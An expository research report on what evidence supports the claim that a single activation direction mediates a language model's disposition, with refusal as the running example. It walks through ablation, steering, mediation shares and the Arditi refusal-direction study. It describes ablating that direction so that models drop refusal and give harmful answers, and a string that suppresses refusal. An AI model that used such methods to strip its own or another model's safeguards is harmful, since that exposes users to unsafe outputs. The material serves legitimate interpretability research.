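# Causal criteria for claiming that an activation direction mediates a behavioral disposition

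## What a direction, a disposition and a mediator are

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers in this field often claim that a broad tendency of a language model works through a single direction in the space of those numbers. In the best-known case, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal of harmful requests to one direction in each of 13 chat models. If such a claim is true, an engineer could measure the whole tendency with one number, or strengthen or weaken it by changing that number. But it is easy to make such a claim wrongly, because several weaker facts about a model can be mistaken for a tendency working through a single direction.

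### Directions and coordinates

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each token has its own list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back on. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it and write to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it.

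In this report, an activation *h* is the vector in the residual stream at one token and one layer. A direction *r* is a vector of length 1 in the same space. The activation's coordinate along *r* is the dot product *h·r*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, if the stream had only two dimensions, with *h* = (5, 5) and *r* = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate would be 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.

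It makes sense to study directions that combine several entries of the activation vector, because the individual entries have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior.

### Finding, removing and adding a direction

The most common way to find a direction is to take the difference of means. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for tool use, the tendency to call a calculator or a search engine instead of answering from memory. On two prompts where the model calls a tool, the activations are (5, 5) and (5, 3), which average to (5, 4). On two prompts where it answers directly, they are (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8). The tool prompts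 have coordinates 7 and 5.4 along *r*, and the direct-answer prompts have coordinates 1.4 and 1.

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along *r* while the model runs:

*h′* = *h* − (*h·r*)*r*

For *h* = (5, 5) the coordinate is 7, so the formula subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new coordinate is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and everything at right angles to *r* is as it was. (Zero is not the same as normal, though. The direct-answer prompts averaged 1.2, so ablation has put this activation somewhere neither group of prompts goes.)

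Activation addition, also called steering, pushes the activation along *r* by a chosen amount α:

*h′* = *h* + α*r*

Setting α = 5 moves the direct-answer activation from (3, −1) to (6, 3). Its coordinate rises from 1 to 6, which is inside the range of the tool prompts. The formula also allows much larger values, such as α = 500.

Every layer adds to the stream, so a later layer can restore what an earlier ablation removed. Arditi and colleagues therefore ablated *r* at every layer and every token, though they added it at only one layer. The sign of *r* affects addition but not ablation, because the two minus signs cancel when −*r* replaces *r* in the ablation formula.

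### Dispositions

Philosophers' standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. The glass is fragile because of what it would do, even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the problems with defining this exactly. The definition "it would break if struck" fails for a glass in thick packing, which is still fragile but would survive the blow. Fragility also seems to have many triggers, such as striking, twisting and shaking. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the situations in which something strikes it. Critics answer that nobody knows how to weigh infinitely many situations against one another.

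That account fits language models fairly well, and the objection applies to them too. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a model shows some behavior on prompt *x*, the strength of the disposition is the average of *p*(*x*) over the prompts that could trigger it. That average depends on which prompts are included and how they are weighted. A benchmark is a fixed list of such prompts, and it may cover only a narrow range of them. A model that refuses 98 of 100 blunt harmful requests in English may behave differently when the same request comes in another language, inside a story, or forty messages into a conversation. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues more generally that researchers can detect such structure only by sampling behavior under systematically varied conditions.

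In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models for four traits, among them empathy and impulsiveness. They wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user seeks advice and sampled 20 answers per scenario. For each scenario, they estimated *p*(*x*) as the fraction of answers that recommended the action showing the trait. Asking the models about themselves was a poor substitute for this measurement. Models often endorsed thinking before acting, for example, but then recommended the impulsive option.

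Context can mask a model's disposition, much as packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking. *EigenBench* (2025) put five models under five persona instructions, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and scored all 25 combinations for value alignment. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. Some tendency therefore persisted across personas, but an experimenter who had tried only one persona could easily have mistaken its effect for the model's own disposition. Likewise, if a researcher finds and tests a direction on one benchmark, the result covers only the part of the disposition that the benchmark sampled.

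### Mediators

A mediator is an intermediate step through which part of a cause's effect passes. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease being treated. Aspirin then mediates part of the drug's effect on the disease. To find out how large that part is, a doctor could give the drug and withhold aspirin, or give aspirin to patients who never had the drug. Statisticians call the part that passes through aspirin the indirect effect and the rest the direct effect. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, the behavior corresponds to the patient's health, and the candidate mediator is the coordinate along a direction.

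*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) traces the statistical theory of causal mediation to papers by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to language models, using gender bias as its case. After "The nurse said that", the example model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he". To test a single neuron, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the text and set only that neuron to the value it had taken under "man". If "he" becomes more likely relative to "she", part of the effect of changing the word passes through that neuron.

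Causal effects are much easier to test in models than in patients. Medical researchers can't both give a drug to a person and withhold it from them at the same moment, so they have to compare groups. Researchers studying a model can run it on the same sentence as many times as they like and change any internal value between runs.

Vig and colleagues looked at neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). Both often respond to several unrelated things at once, and much of the field has since moved to directions. Mueller and colleagues note that there are infinitely many directions, so nobody can check them all, and some outside procedure, such as the difference of means, has to pick one. From 2023, a growing number of steering studies added directions to running models to change their behavior. Arditi and colleagues' refusal study combined addition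 with ablation, a pairing close to the doctor's two experiments.

### Predicting, changing and using

"This direction mediates tool use" can mean that the direction predicts tool use, that moving activations along it changes tool use, or that the model's inputs ordinarily affect its tool use through this direction. Only the last is mediation in the full sense, and it needs the most evidence.

A direction can predict a behavior without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain. Researchers test prediction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off the activations. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B that perfectly separated activations at the start of a tool call from those at the start of a reasoning step on validation data. Yet when they steered along the probe's direction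 to suppress tool use, the model still made 1.235 tool calls per math problem on average, compared with 0.235 when they used a plain difference of means. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests this happens because probes pick up patterns along directions that have little effect on anything downstream. Confining the probes to directions that do have an effect made them much better for steering and only slightly worse at detection. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites the opposite case, in which steering worked where a probe could read nothing.

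More careful papers slip when they move from showing that a direction can change a behavior to claiming that the model ordinarily uses it. A large enough push along a direction can change the behavior either way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large the push was. They gave models prompts with scrambled worked examples and steered them back to the intended task, which was putting verbs into the past tense for a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation for a Llama model. They compared the result with the gain from copying in the unscrambled prompt's activations at every remaining layer. Steering achieved 54% of the gain from copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the scrambled and unscrambled activations. Scaled down to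 that typical length, they achieved 0.7% and 1.7%. The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show how common this is. It does show that a vector can control a behavior without resembling anything the model does when it isn't steered.

Chen and colleagues tested a vector pointing from tool calls toward reasoning. In all five models they tried, adding the vector reduced tool use and ablating it increased tool use. The ablation result is puzzling because ablation removes the component along the vector whether it is positive or negative. Activations at tool calls lay mostly on the negative side and those at reasoning steps near zero, so on a simple linear picture ablation should have moved the tool-call activations toward the reasoning ones and made tool calls rarer. Chen and colleagues leave the mismatch unexplained, but point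 out that in a conversation of many steps each altered step changes the ones after it. The direction clearly has some effect on tool use, but the opposite effects of adding and ablating it don't establish how the model ordinarily uses it, or whether it does.

Experiments on small, well-defined tasks can provide evidence that a model uses an internal representation. Shih and colleagues also trained models to track a puzzle and write down its state after each move. They then altered the internal record of one state, left the visible text unchanged, and observed the next step. In two versions of the puzzle, the models applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% when they edited a random subspace of the same size. The puzzle's rules determine what should follow from each state, so a model that continues correctly from the altered state must be computing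 from it. Refusal and tool use have no such rules, which is a large part of why claims about them are hard to settle.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how causally one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", and they blame loose terminology more than unreliable findings. They make only a modest claim for steering, which is that it identifies a "control handle".

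Showing that a handle is also a mediator takes several tests. *Necessity* means that the disposition weakens or disappears when a researcher removes the direction, and *sufficiency* means that it appears when a researcher adds the direction where it was absent. *Completeness*, a stronger requirement, means that the direction accounts for the disposition across the whole range of prompts that trigger it. *Specificity* means that the intervention changes the disposition and little else. Any part of the disposition that remains after removal, called the residual behavior, needs a separate explanation, and a result that passes every other test may no longer hold after further training. Mueller and colleagues have near-equivalents for completeness and specificity, which they call generality and selectivity, and they report that researchers seldom measure either.

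## Stating a mediation claim that evidence could refute

The claim that refusal works through a certain direction is hard to refute unless it specifies the requests, the edit and the size of the expected effect. If a model still refuses some requests after a researcher removes the direction, a defender can honestly reply that those requests were unusual, that the edit should have covered more layers, or that "works through" only meant "partly works through". According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about a model's internals needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

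### What to fix before the test

An invented claim about refusal shows how much there is to specify:

> The test set is 300 harmful requests that were not used to find *r*, a third of them in languages other than English. Replacing the coordinate along *r* with its average value on harmless requests, at every layer and token, lowers the model's refusal rate on this set by at least 50 percentage points, as judged by human raters. The same edit along a direction fitted to scrambled labels lowers it by less than 10 points. The claim is false if either prediction fails.

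The requests have to be new because a direction can fit incidental features of the prompts used to find it. The other languages matter because the claim is about a disposition, which should show up on more than one benchmark.

The claim names human raters because automatic measures of refusal can disagree. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and separately used a safety classifier to judge whether the content was harmful. After they disabled the refusal direction, Llama-3 70B responded to a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round. That answer contains no refusal phrase but is safe. Qwen 72B opened one answer by declining and then supplied the harmful material. A researcher who could choose between the two scores afterwards could report a larger or smaller effect from the same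 answers.

The claim should also specify the edit. Mueller and colleagues point out that a researcher can replace an internal value with its value on another prompt, with a constant such as zero, or with a noisy version of itself, and that this choice changes which components appear important. The value from the other kind of prompt is the natural choice for a mediation claim, which concerns the prompt's effect through the coordinate. The claim should also state which layers and tokens are edited, because an edit at only the last token leaves the direction unchanged at earlier tokens, and later layers can copy the information from there.

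The comparison with scrambled labels comes from Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, who tested whether models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it. The cause was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. In the strongest case, editing along a direction for this cue had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure with the cue labels scrambled reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

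The claim should give a number for the effect size, because statistical significance doesn't measure how large an effect is. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies capitulation, a model's tendency to give up its answer under pressure. In one small model, a direction predicted capitulation significantly better than chance, yet ablating it changed nothing. In another model, ablating a direction with a better prediction score cut the number of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Whether 4.8 points is enough to call the direction "causally load-bearing" depends on what the reader expected, and a threshold stated beforehand would have settled that. Researchers can also use the threshold to decide how many prompts to collect. With 100 prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to reliably detect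 a 4.8-point effect.

These choices can change a study's conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis behind a claim about a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task, using only choices that a reasonable researcher could defend. Two such analyses of the same model on the same task reached different conclusions 73% of the time, above the 20% limit set in advance. The most common conclusion (41% of analyses) placed the behavior in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late ones. Claims about directions involve fewer choices, so they may be more stable, but there is no reason to assume that these choices don't affect them.

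*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and that its author can't replace it with a weaker one without saying so. Eftekharizadeh adds that a failed test supports only the verdict "not established" for the pathway tested. The two positions are compatible. If refusal drops by 30 points in the invented test, the claim about *r* is false as written, but another direction, or the same one with a different edit, might do better. A claim about either would be new and would need new prompts.

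### How much of the effect passes through the direction

A mediation claim should also specify how much of the prompt's influence passes through the direction. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. A researcher reruns the harmful prompts with the coordinate along *r* set to a value typical of harmless prompts, and refusal falls to 20%. Rerunning the harmless prompts with the coordinate set to a value typical of harmful ones raises refusal to 60%.

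| Refusal rate | Harmless coordinate | Harmful coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 5% | 60% |
| Harmful prompts | 20% | 95% |

The *total effect* is the difference between the two unedited cases, 95 − 5 = 90 points. The *indirect effect* is the result of changing only the coordinate, and the *direct effect* is the result of changing everything about the prompt except the coordinate.

Two correct calculations give different mediated shares. On harmful prompts, changing the coordinate removes 95 − 20 = 75 points, so the share is 75/90, or 83%. On harmless prompts, changing the coordinate adds 60 − 5 = 55 points, so the share is 55/90, or 61%.

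The gap comes from *interaction*, which means that the coordinate has a different effect depending on the rest of the prompt. If the two influences simply added up, the harmful coordinate would contribute 55 points and the rest of a harmful prompt would contribute 15 (the step from 5% to 20%). The model would then refuse 5 + 55 + 15 = 75% of harmful prompts. It actually refuses 95%, and the other 20 points appear only when both are present:

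interaction = 95 − 60 − 20 + 5 = 20

Removing the coordinate from a harmful prompt loses both the 55 points and those 20, while adding it to a harmless prompt gains only the 55.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give simplified medical cases of the two extremes. Acid reflux inflames the gullet, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. Inflammation without reflux therefore causes no cancer, so the mediated share is 0% when measured by inducing inflammation alone. Preventing inflammation in someone with reflux prevents all the cancer the reflux would cause, so the share is 100% when measured that way. High radiation exposure does permanent damage that causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so both measurements give 100%.

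Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the edit on harmful prompts noising and the edit on harmless prompts denoising, and treat them as tests of different things. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two differ by exactly the interaction term above. Its size depends on how far changing the prompt moves the mediator, how far it moves everything else, and how nonlinear the later layers are. They also compared how noising and denoising rank attention heads by importance. On a grammar task where the paired prompts differ by a single word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On a name-completion task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. A typical harmful request and a typical harmless one have almost no words in common, so the interaction is probably large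 in studies of refusal.

This is easy to miss because the same term is used for both quantities. In Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the "natural indirect effect" is the 55 points, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues use that name for the 75. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes the approach of the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, who calculate the fraction of an effect that bypasses the mediator. Here that fraction is 15/90, which leaves 83% for the mediator and so credits it with all of the interaction. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total in linear systems, but that guarantee doesn't extend to language models, which are nonlinear.

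The shares also depend on the scale used to measure refusal. Some researchers use log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Converting the four rates in the table to log-odds changes the shares from 83% and 61% to 74% and 57%. A claim that "at least three quarters of the effect passes through *r*" is therefore true for only one of these four calculations.

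### Three levels of causal claim

Even a carefully measured share does not establish whether *r* is the only route to refusal. Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims into Pearl's three levels, using refusal as their example.

At the first level, *association*, a researcher only observes. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. At the second level, *intervention*, the researcher sets the activations to chosen values and compares refusal rates. If the rates differ, the researcher can say that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but can't call the edited part *the* refusal mechanism or predict what will happen with a new kind of prompt.

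The third level, *counterfactual*, concerns a single run. For example, if a model has complied with a harmful request, the question is what change to its activations would have made it refuse that request. Extending the answer to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works.

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often run a second-level experiment and describe it in third-level terms. The experiment typically shows that editing part of a model changes its behavior on average over many prompts, and researchers may then conclude that the part is necessary for the behavior or is its mechanism. But Joshi and colleagues define necessity to mean that the output for a specific input would have been different without the part, which an average effect does not establish. For example, if ablating *r* halves a model's refusal rate, it may have halved the chance of refusal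 on every prompt, or it may have eliminated refusal on half the prompts and had no effect on the rest. The second possibility would suggest that the model has another way of producing refusal on the remaining prompts.

They also say that a third-level claim requires a structural model, an explicit account of how the hidden variables interact and what stays fixed. This seems too strict for a claim of necessity on a single prompt. Mueller and colleagues note that a network's own computation graph is a full causal graph from input to output. If the model always picks its most probable next token, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one edit and see what would have happened. So a paper could support a claim of necessity by reporting results prompt by prompt. The requirement makes more sense when a claim is about concepts such as "harm" or "honesty", because the computation graph has no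 labels for which activations represent them.

Uniqueness is harder to establish, because a direction can pass both the removal test and the addition test without being the only mediator. For example, one direction in layer 10 might encode that a request is harmful and activate a second direction in layer 20, which produces the refusal. Removing either direction would stop the refusal, and adding either would cause it. Two research teams could each find a different one, run sound experiments, and wrongly conclude that theirs is the only direction that mediates refusal.

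The coding scheme of Joshi and colleagues puts "mediates" and "is sufficient for" at the second level, and "necessary", "encodes", "represents" and "*the* circuit" at the third. Not everyone follows this convention. Language models did the coding, with some human checks, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the level of a claim (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### The founding study

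Work on refusal directions began in 2023, when Nina Panickssery proposed looking for one and Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso ran initial experiments on Llama-2 7B. By then, Panickssery and colleagues had found a steering vector that changed refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in longer answers.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then used a separate validation set to pick one of the resulting vectors.

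They then ran two main experiments. In the first, they gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark with ten categories of harm, including fraud, disinformation and physical harm. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. In the second, they gave each model 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, and added the vector. The models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

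The effect of adding the vector varied between models. On the harmless validation prompts, it gave Llama-3 8B average log-odds of 7.7 for opening with a typical refusal word, which is close to certainty. For Llama-3 70B the average was 0.13, barely better than even. Both met the threshold for counting a vector as able to induce refusal, which was log-odds of zero.

In a smaller experiment that did not edit the activations, Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 1.8B 128 harmful instructions, each followed by a string known to stop the model from refusing. With the string added, activations pointed much less along the refusal direction and resembled those on harmless prompts. Random strings of the same length had little effect. This result is only an association, and it covers one model and one refusal-suppressing string, but it bears on whether the model ordinarily uses the direction because a change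 in the input changed the activations and the behavior together.

Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as "more of an existence proof" that such a direction exists than a careful study of how to find the best one. They warn that the result may not hold for untested models, especially larger or proprietary ones. They also say that the direction's meaning is unclear. It might stand for "harm" or "danger", or it might not match any concept that people have a word for. They filtered out harmful prompts that a model would probably answer and harmless prompts that it would probably refuse, so the results provide little evidence about borderline requests.

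### Which wordings the study supports

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean any of several claims, some much stronger than others. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, using the levels of Joshi and colleagues.

| Claim | Level | Support from Arditi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ along *r* | 1 | Yes |
| Removing or adding *r* changes refusal on the tested prompts | 2 | Yes, in all 13 models |
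| A stated share of the prompt's effect on refusal passes through *r* | 2 | Not measured |
| Refusal in general needs *r* | 3 | Only for blunt requests like those tested |
| *r* represents refusal, or harm | 3 | No, and they don't claim it |
| *r* is the only direction that mediates refusal | 3 | No |

Most of the ambiguity in the title "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" comes from the word "single." It can mean that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off, or that only one direction can do so. The experiments support the first reading, and the phrase "existence proof" suggests that Arditi and colleagues meant this one. A reader who sees only the title could easily assume the second.

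The paper also calls the direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. "Sufficient" is reasonable for the harmless prompts tested, with the caveat about Llama-3 70B. "Necessary" is reasonable for most of the harmful prompts, and the models' scores on most general tests barely changed, which makes it less likely that the ablation simply broke them. But "necessary" goes too far as a claim about refusal as a disposition, because refusal covers far more kinds of request than one benchmark does.

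Neither of the two main experiments measures a mediated share. Ablation sets the coordinate to zero rather than to its usual harmless value, so the drop in refusal could be larger or smaller than a true swap would produce. Addition comes closer, because the added vector is as long as the average gap between harmful and harmless activations where that gap was measured. But the vector was added at every token, including tokens where the usual gap may be quite different. A researcher would have to swap typical values in both directions and report both numbers to fill in the third row of the table.

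## Choosing the direction before testing it

A mediation claim is about a particular direction *r*, but different methods can produce quite different directions from the same model and prompts. A badly chosen direction may fail a test that a better one would have passed. It is also a mistake to choose a direction because it did well on a test and then report passing the same test as a result.

### Difference of means, probes and optimization

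The difference of means ignores how widely activations scatter around the two averages, which is not a problem if the scatter is about the same in every direction. It also includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts tend to be longer than the harmless ones, the resulting direction will partly represent length.

A probe takes the scatter into account. In the earlier tool-use example, the two averages differed by (3, 4), but within each group the second entry had twice the variance of the first, which makes it a less reliable sign of which group an activation belongs to. The *Fisher discriminant* is the direction that best separates two groups relative to their scatter:

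*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary within a group, separately and together. For the tool-use activations, *w* is (10, 7), or (0.82, 0.57) when scaled to length 1, compared with (0.6, 0.8) for the difference of means. The group averages are 7.6 standard deviations apart along the discriminant and 6.1 along the difference of means.

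Logistic regression, a very common kind of probe, finds the same direction given plenty of data and two bell-shaped groups with equal scatter. But activations have thousands of entries, and researchers often have only a few hundred prompts, so many directions separate the training prompts perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a weakly regularized logistic probe then tends toward the direction with the widest margin between the groups. The few prompts closest to the boundary determine that direction, so a few unusual ones can tilt it.

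The best detector is usually not the best steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions from a covariance-adjusted discriminant to the difference of means, and tested each as a detector and as a steering vector for truthfulness and sentiment on three models. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The best detectors scored a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. The best steering vectors were much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers 21% to 64% as far as the difference of means did.

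This happens because a good detector has to cancel out irrelevant variation, so its direction includes components that only cancel noise. Pushing an activation along those components doesn't make it more like the activations of the other group. The difference of means, by contrast, is the average difference between the groups' activations.

The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, but it may not hold for every disposition. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found it in Llama-3.1 8B for deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations. For sycophancy, the difference of means detected best and a form of logistic regression steered best. They suspect the data caused this result, because their sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word. Averaging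 over the whole reply diluted that difference, while the logistic regression had learned to concentrate on the answer. They also chose the layers by how well the difference of means performed, which they acknowledge gave it a mild advantage. The steering rankings are based on the model's yes-or-no verdicts on whether a transcript showed the behavior. When the model wrote its own replies, steering changed the graded behavior very little in most of the tests.

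A researcher can also search directly for a direction with the desired effects instead of computing one from averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step so that ablating or adding it changed refusal, with a penalty if ablation altered the answers to harmless prompts. Ablating the resulting directions had smaller side effects than ablating the difference of means. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the loss of accuracy was about 40% smaller on average.

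Optimization can find a direction that has the right effects but that the model seldom or never uses. Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of activation space in which every direction they sampled affected refusal. They used the difference-of-means direction to generate their training targets and worked at the layer it came from, so their method isn't a fully independent check on the difference of means.

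### Choosing a direction by its effect

Arditi and colleagues used the difference of means to compute many candidate vectors, then searched among them. In Llama-3 8B, the chat template puts five tokens after the user's instruction and the model has 32 layers, which gives 160 candidates. They scored each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts and kept the one whose ablation lowered refusal the most, provided that it also induced refusal when added, had little effect on harmless prompts when ablated, and came from the first 80% of the layers. The layer limit was meant to exclude directions that merely block the words that refusals open with.

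Picking the best of 160 candidates can make useless directions look good. Suppose that ablating any of them just reshuffles a model's answers at random, so that the true refusal rate stays at 50%. On 32 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 9 points. If the 160 measurements were independent, the lowest would typically be about 24 points below the true rate, and a researcher who reported that number would be reporting pure luck. (Neighboring layers give similar vectors, so the real figure would be smaller.)

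Testing the direction on new prompts removes this problem, because luck on one set of prompts doesn't carry over to another. Arditi and colleagues made sure that no harmful instruction appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the effects they found on the test prompts were far too large to result from selection.

But testing on new prompts can't show that the model represents refusal at the chosen location. A search for directions that work will return one if any exist, so "existence proof" is a fair name for the result. The chosen locations also varied a lot. The vector came from the last token in nine of the 13 models, from the fifth-last in three and from the second-last in one. It came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The models may differ that much, or many locations may work and small differences in score may have determined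 which one was chosen.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test of where a model represents its tool choice. The experimenters took pairs of runs, computed the difference between their activations at the last prompt token, and split it into a part along the steering direction and a remainder. The part along the steering direction accounted for some of the difference in tool choice, more than a random direction of matched size did, but the remainder also had a substantial effect. So the tool choice depends partly on the model's own activations along the steering direction. The test covered only 16 to 24 pairs per model.

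### Keeping the choice separate from the test

The simplest protection is to fix the direction before looking at any test result. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) built a refusal-related direction from 64 development scenes, froze it, and then applied it to 13 cases that shared no scene with the development set. It also chose the layer on development data and confirmed the choice on another set. The layer, token position, sign and strength all need to be frozen before testing, because a researcher who can still adjust any of them after seeing the results is still searching for an effect rather than testing for one.

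Sadeghi and Becker went further and wrote down their thresholds for passing. To test whether some intermediate direction steers better than the difference of means, they picked the best one on one set of held-out examples and measured it on another, requiring an improvement of at least 10%. For truthfulness, the largest improvement was 9.6%, so they recorded a failure. For sentiment, improvements of 27% to 56% passed. But when they repeated the experiment and used the same kind of text to find the direction and to steer, the improvement disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. A held-out set drawn from the same source as the original data would not have revealed this.

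Another check is to extract the direction in more than one way and compare the results. The usual measure is the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

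Agreement of this kind supports the choice of formula but not the choice of prompts. If the honest examples were all longer than the dishonest ones, both methods would pick up length and still agree closely. A stronger check uses a different contrast. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) looks for the main direction in which alignment training moves a model's activations. At first, this direction had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.37 with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, because training had shifted the activations on all prompts in a similar way. Subtracting that shared shift raised the cosines to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen. These are well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a cosine of 0.50 means only a quarter of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

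Low agreement doesn't show that either direction is useless. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors pointing in clearly different directions can have the same effect on behavior. It concludes that successful steering alone can't justify saying that a vector represents a concept.

### Confounded directions

Even a direction that is fixed before being tested on new prompts can mostly represent something other than the intended behavior. In 2026, an independent researcher posted an experiment on an online forum that shows how this can go unnoticed. The researcher extracted directions for refusal and sycophancy from models in four families, using both difference of means and logistic regression, and tested whether each direction could be used to detect, steer, and silence the behavior. Silencing means making the behavior rarer by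 ablating the direction.

Nearly all the directions detected well, scoring at least 0.91 on held-out data, where 0.5 is chance. (The difference of means for refusal in Mistral was an exception, at 0.49.) All of them could steer. But many failed to silence:

| Model and behavior | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Silences | Silences |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Fails: refusal rises 3 points | Silences |
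| Llama-3, sycophancy | Silences | No effect |
| Mistral, refusal | Fails | Fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

A researcher who had tested only detection and steering would have accepted the Gemma-2 direction. The forum researcher's explanation is that the difference of means mixes the part that drives the behavior with confounds such as formality or sentence length.

A small example shows how the behavior can survive ablation. Suppose that the first entry of an activation drives refusal and the second only tracks prompt length. In the training data, harmful prompts score 1 higher on the first entry and, because they happen to be long, 3 higher on the second. The difference of means is then (1, 3), which mostly measures length. A new harmful prompt of ordinary length differs from a harmless one by (1, 0). Ablating the direction removes (0.1, 0.3) from this difference and leaves (0.9, −0.3), so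 90% of the signal that drives refusal remains. Steering would still work, because adding a large enough multiple of (1, 3) raises the first entry enough to cause refusal.

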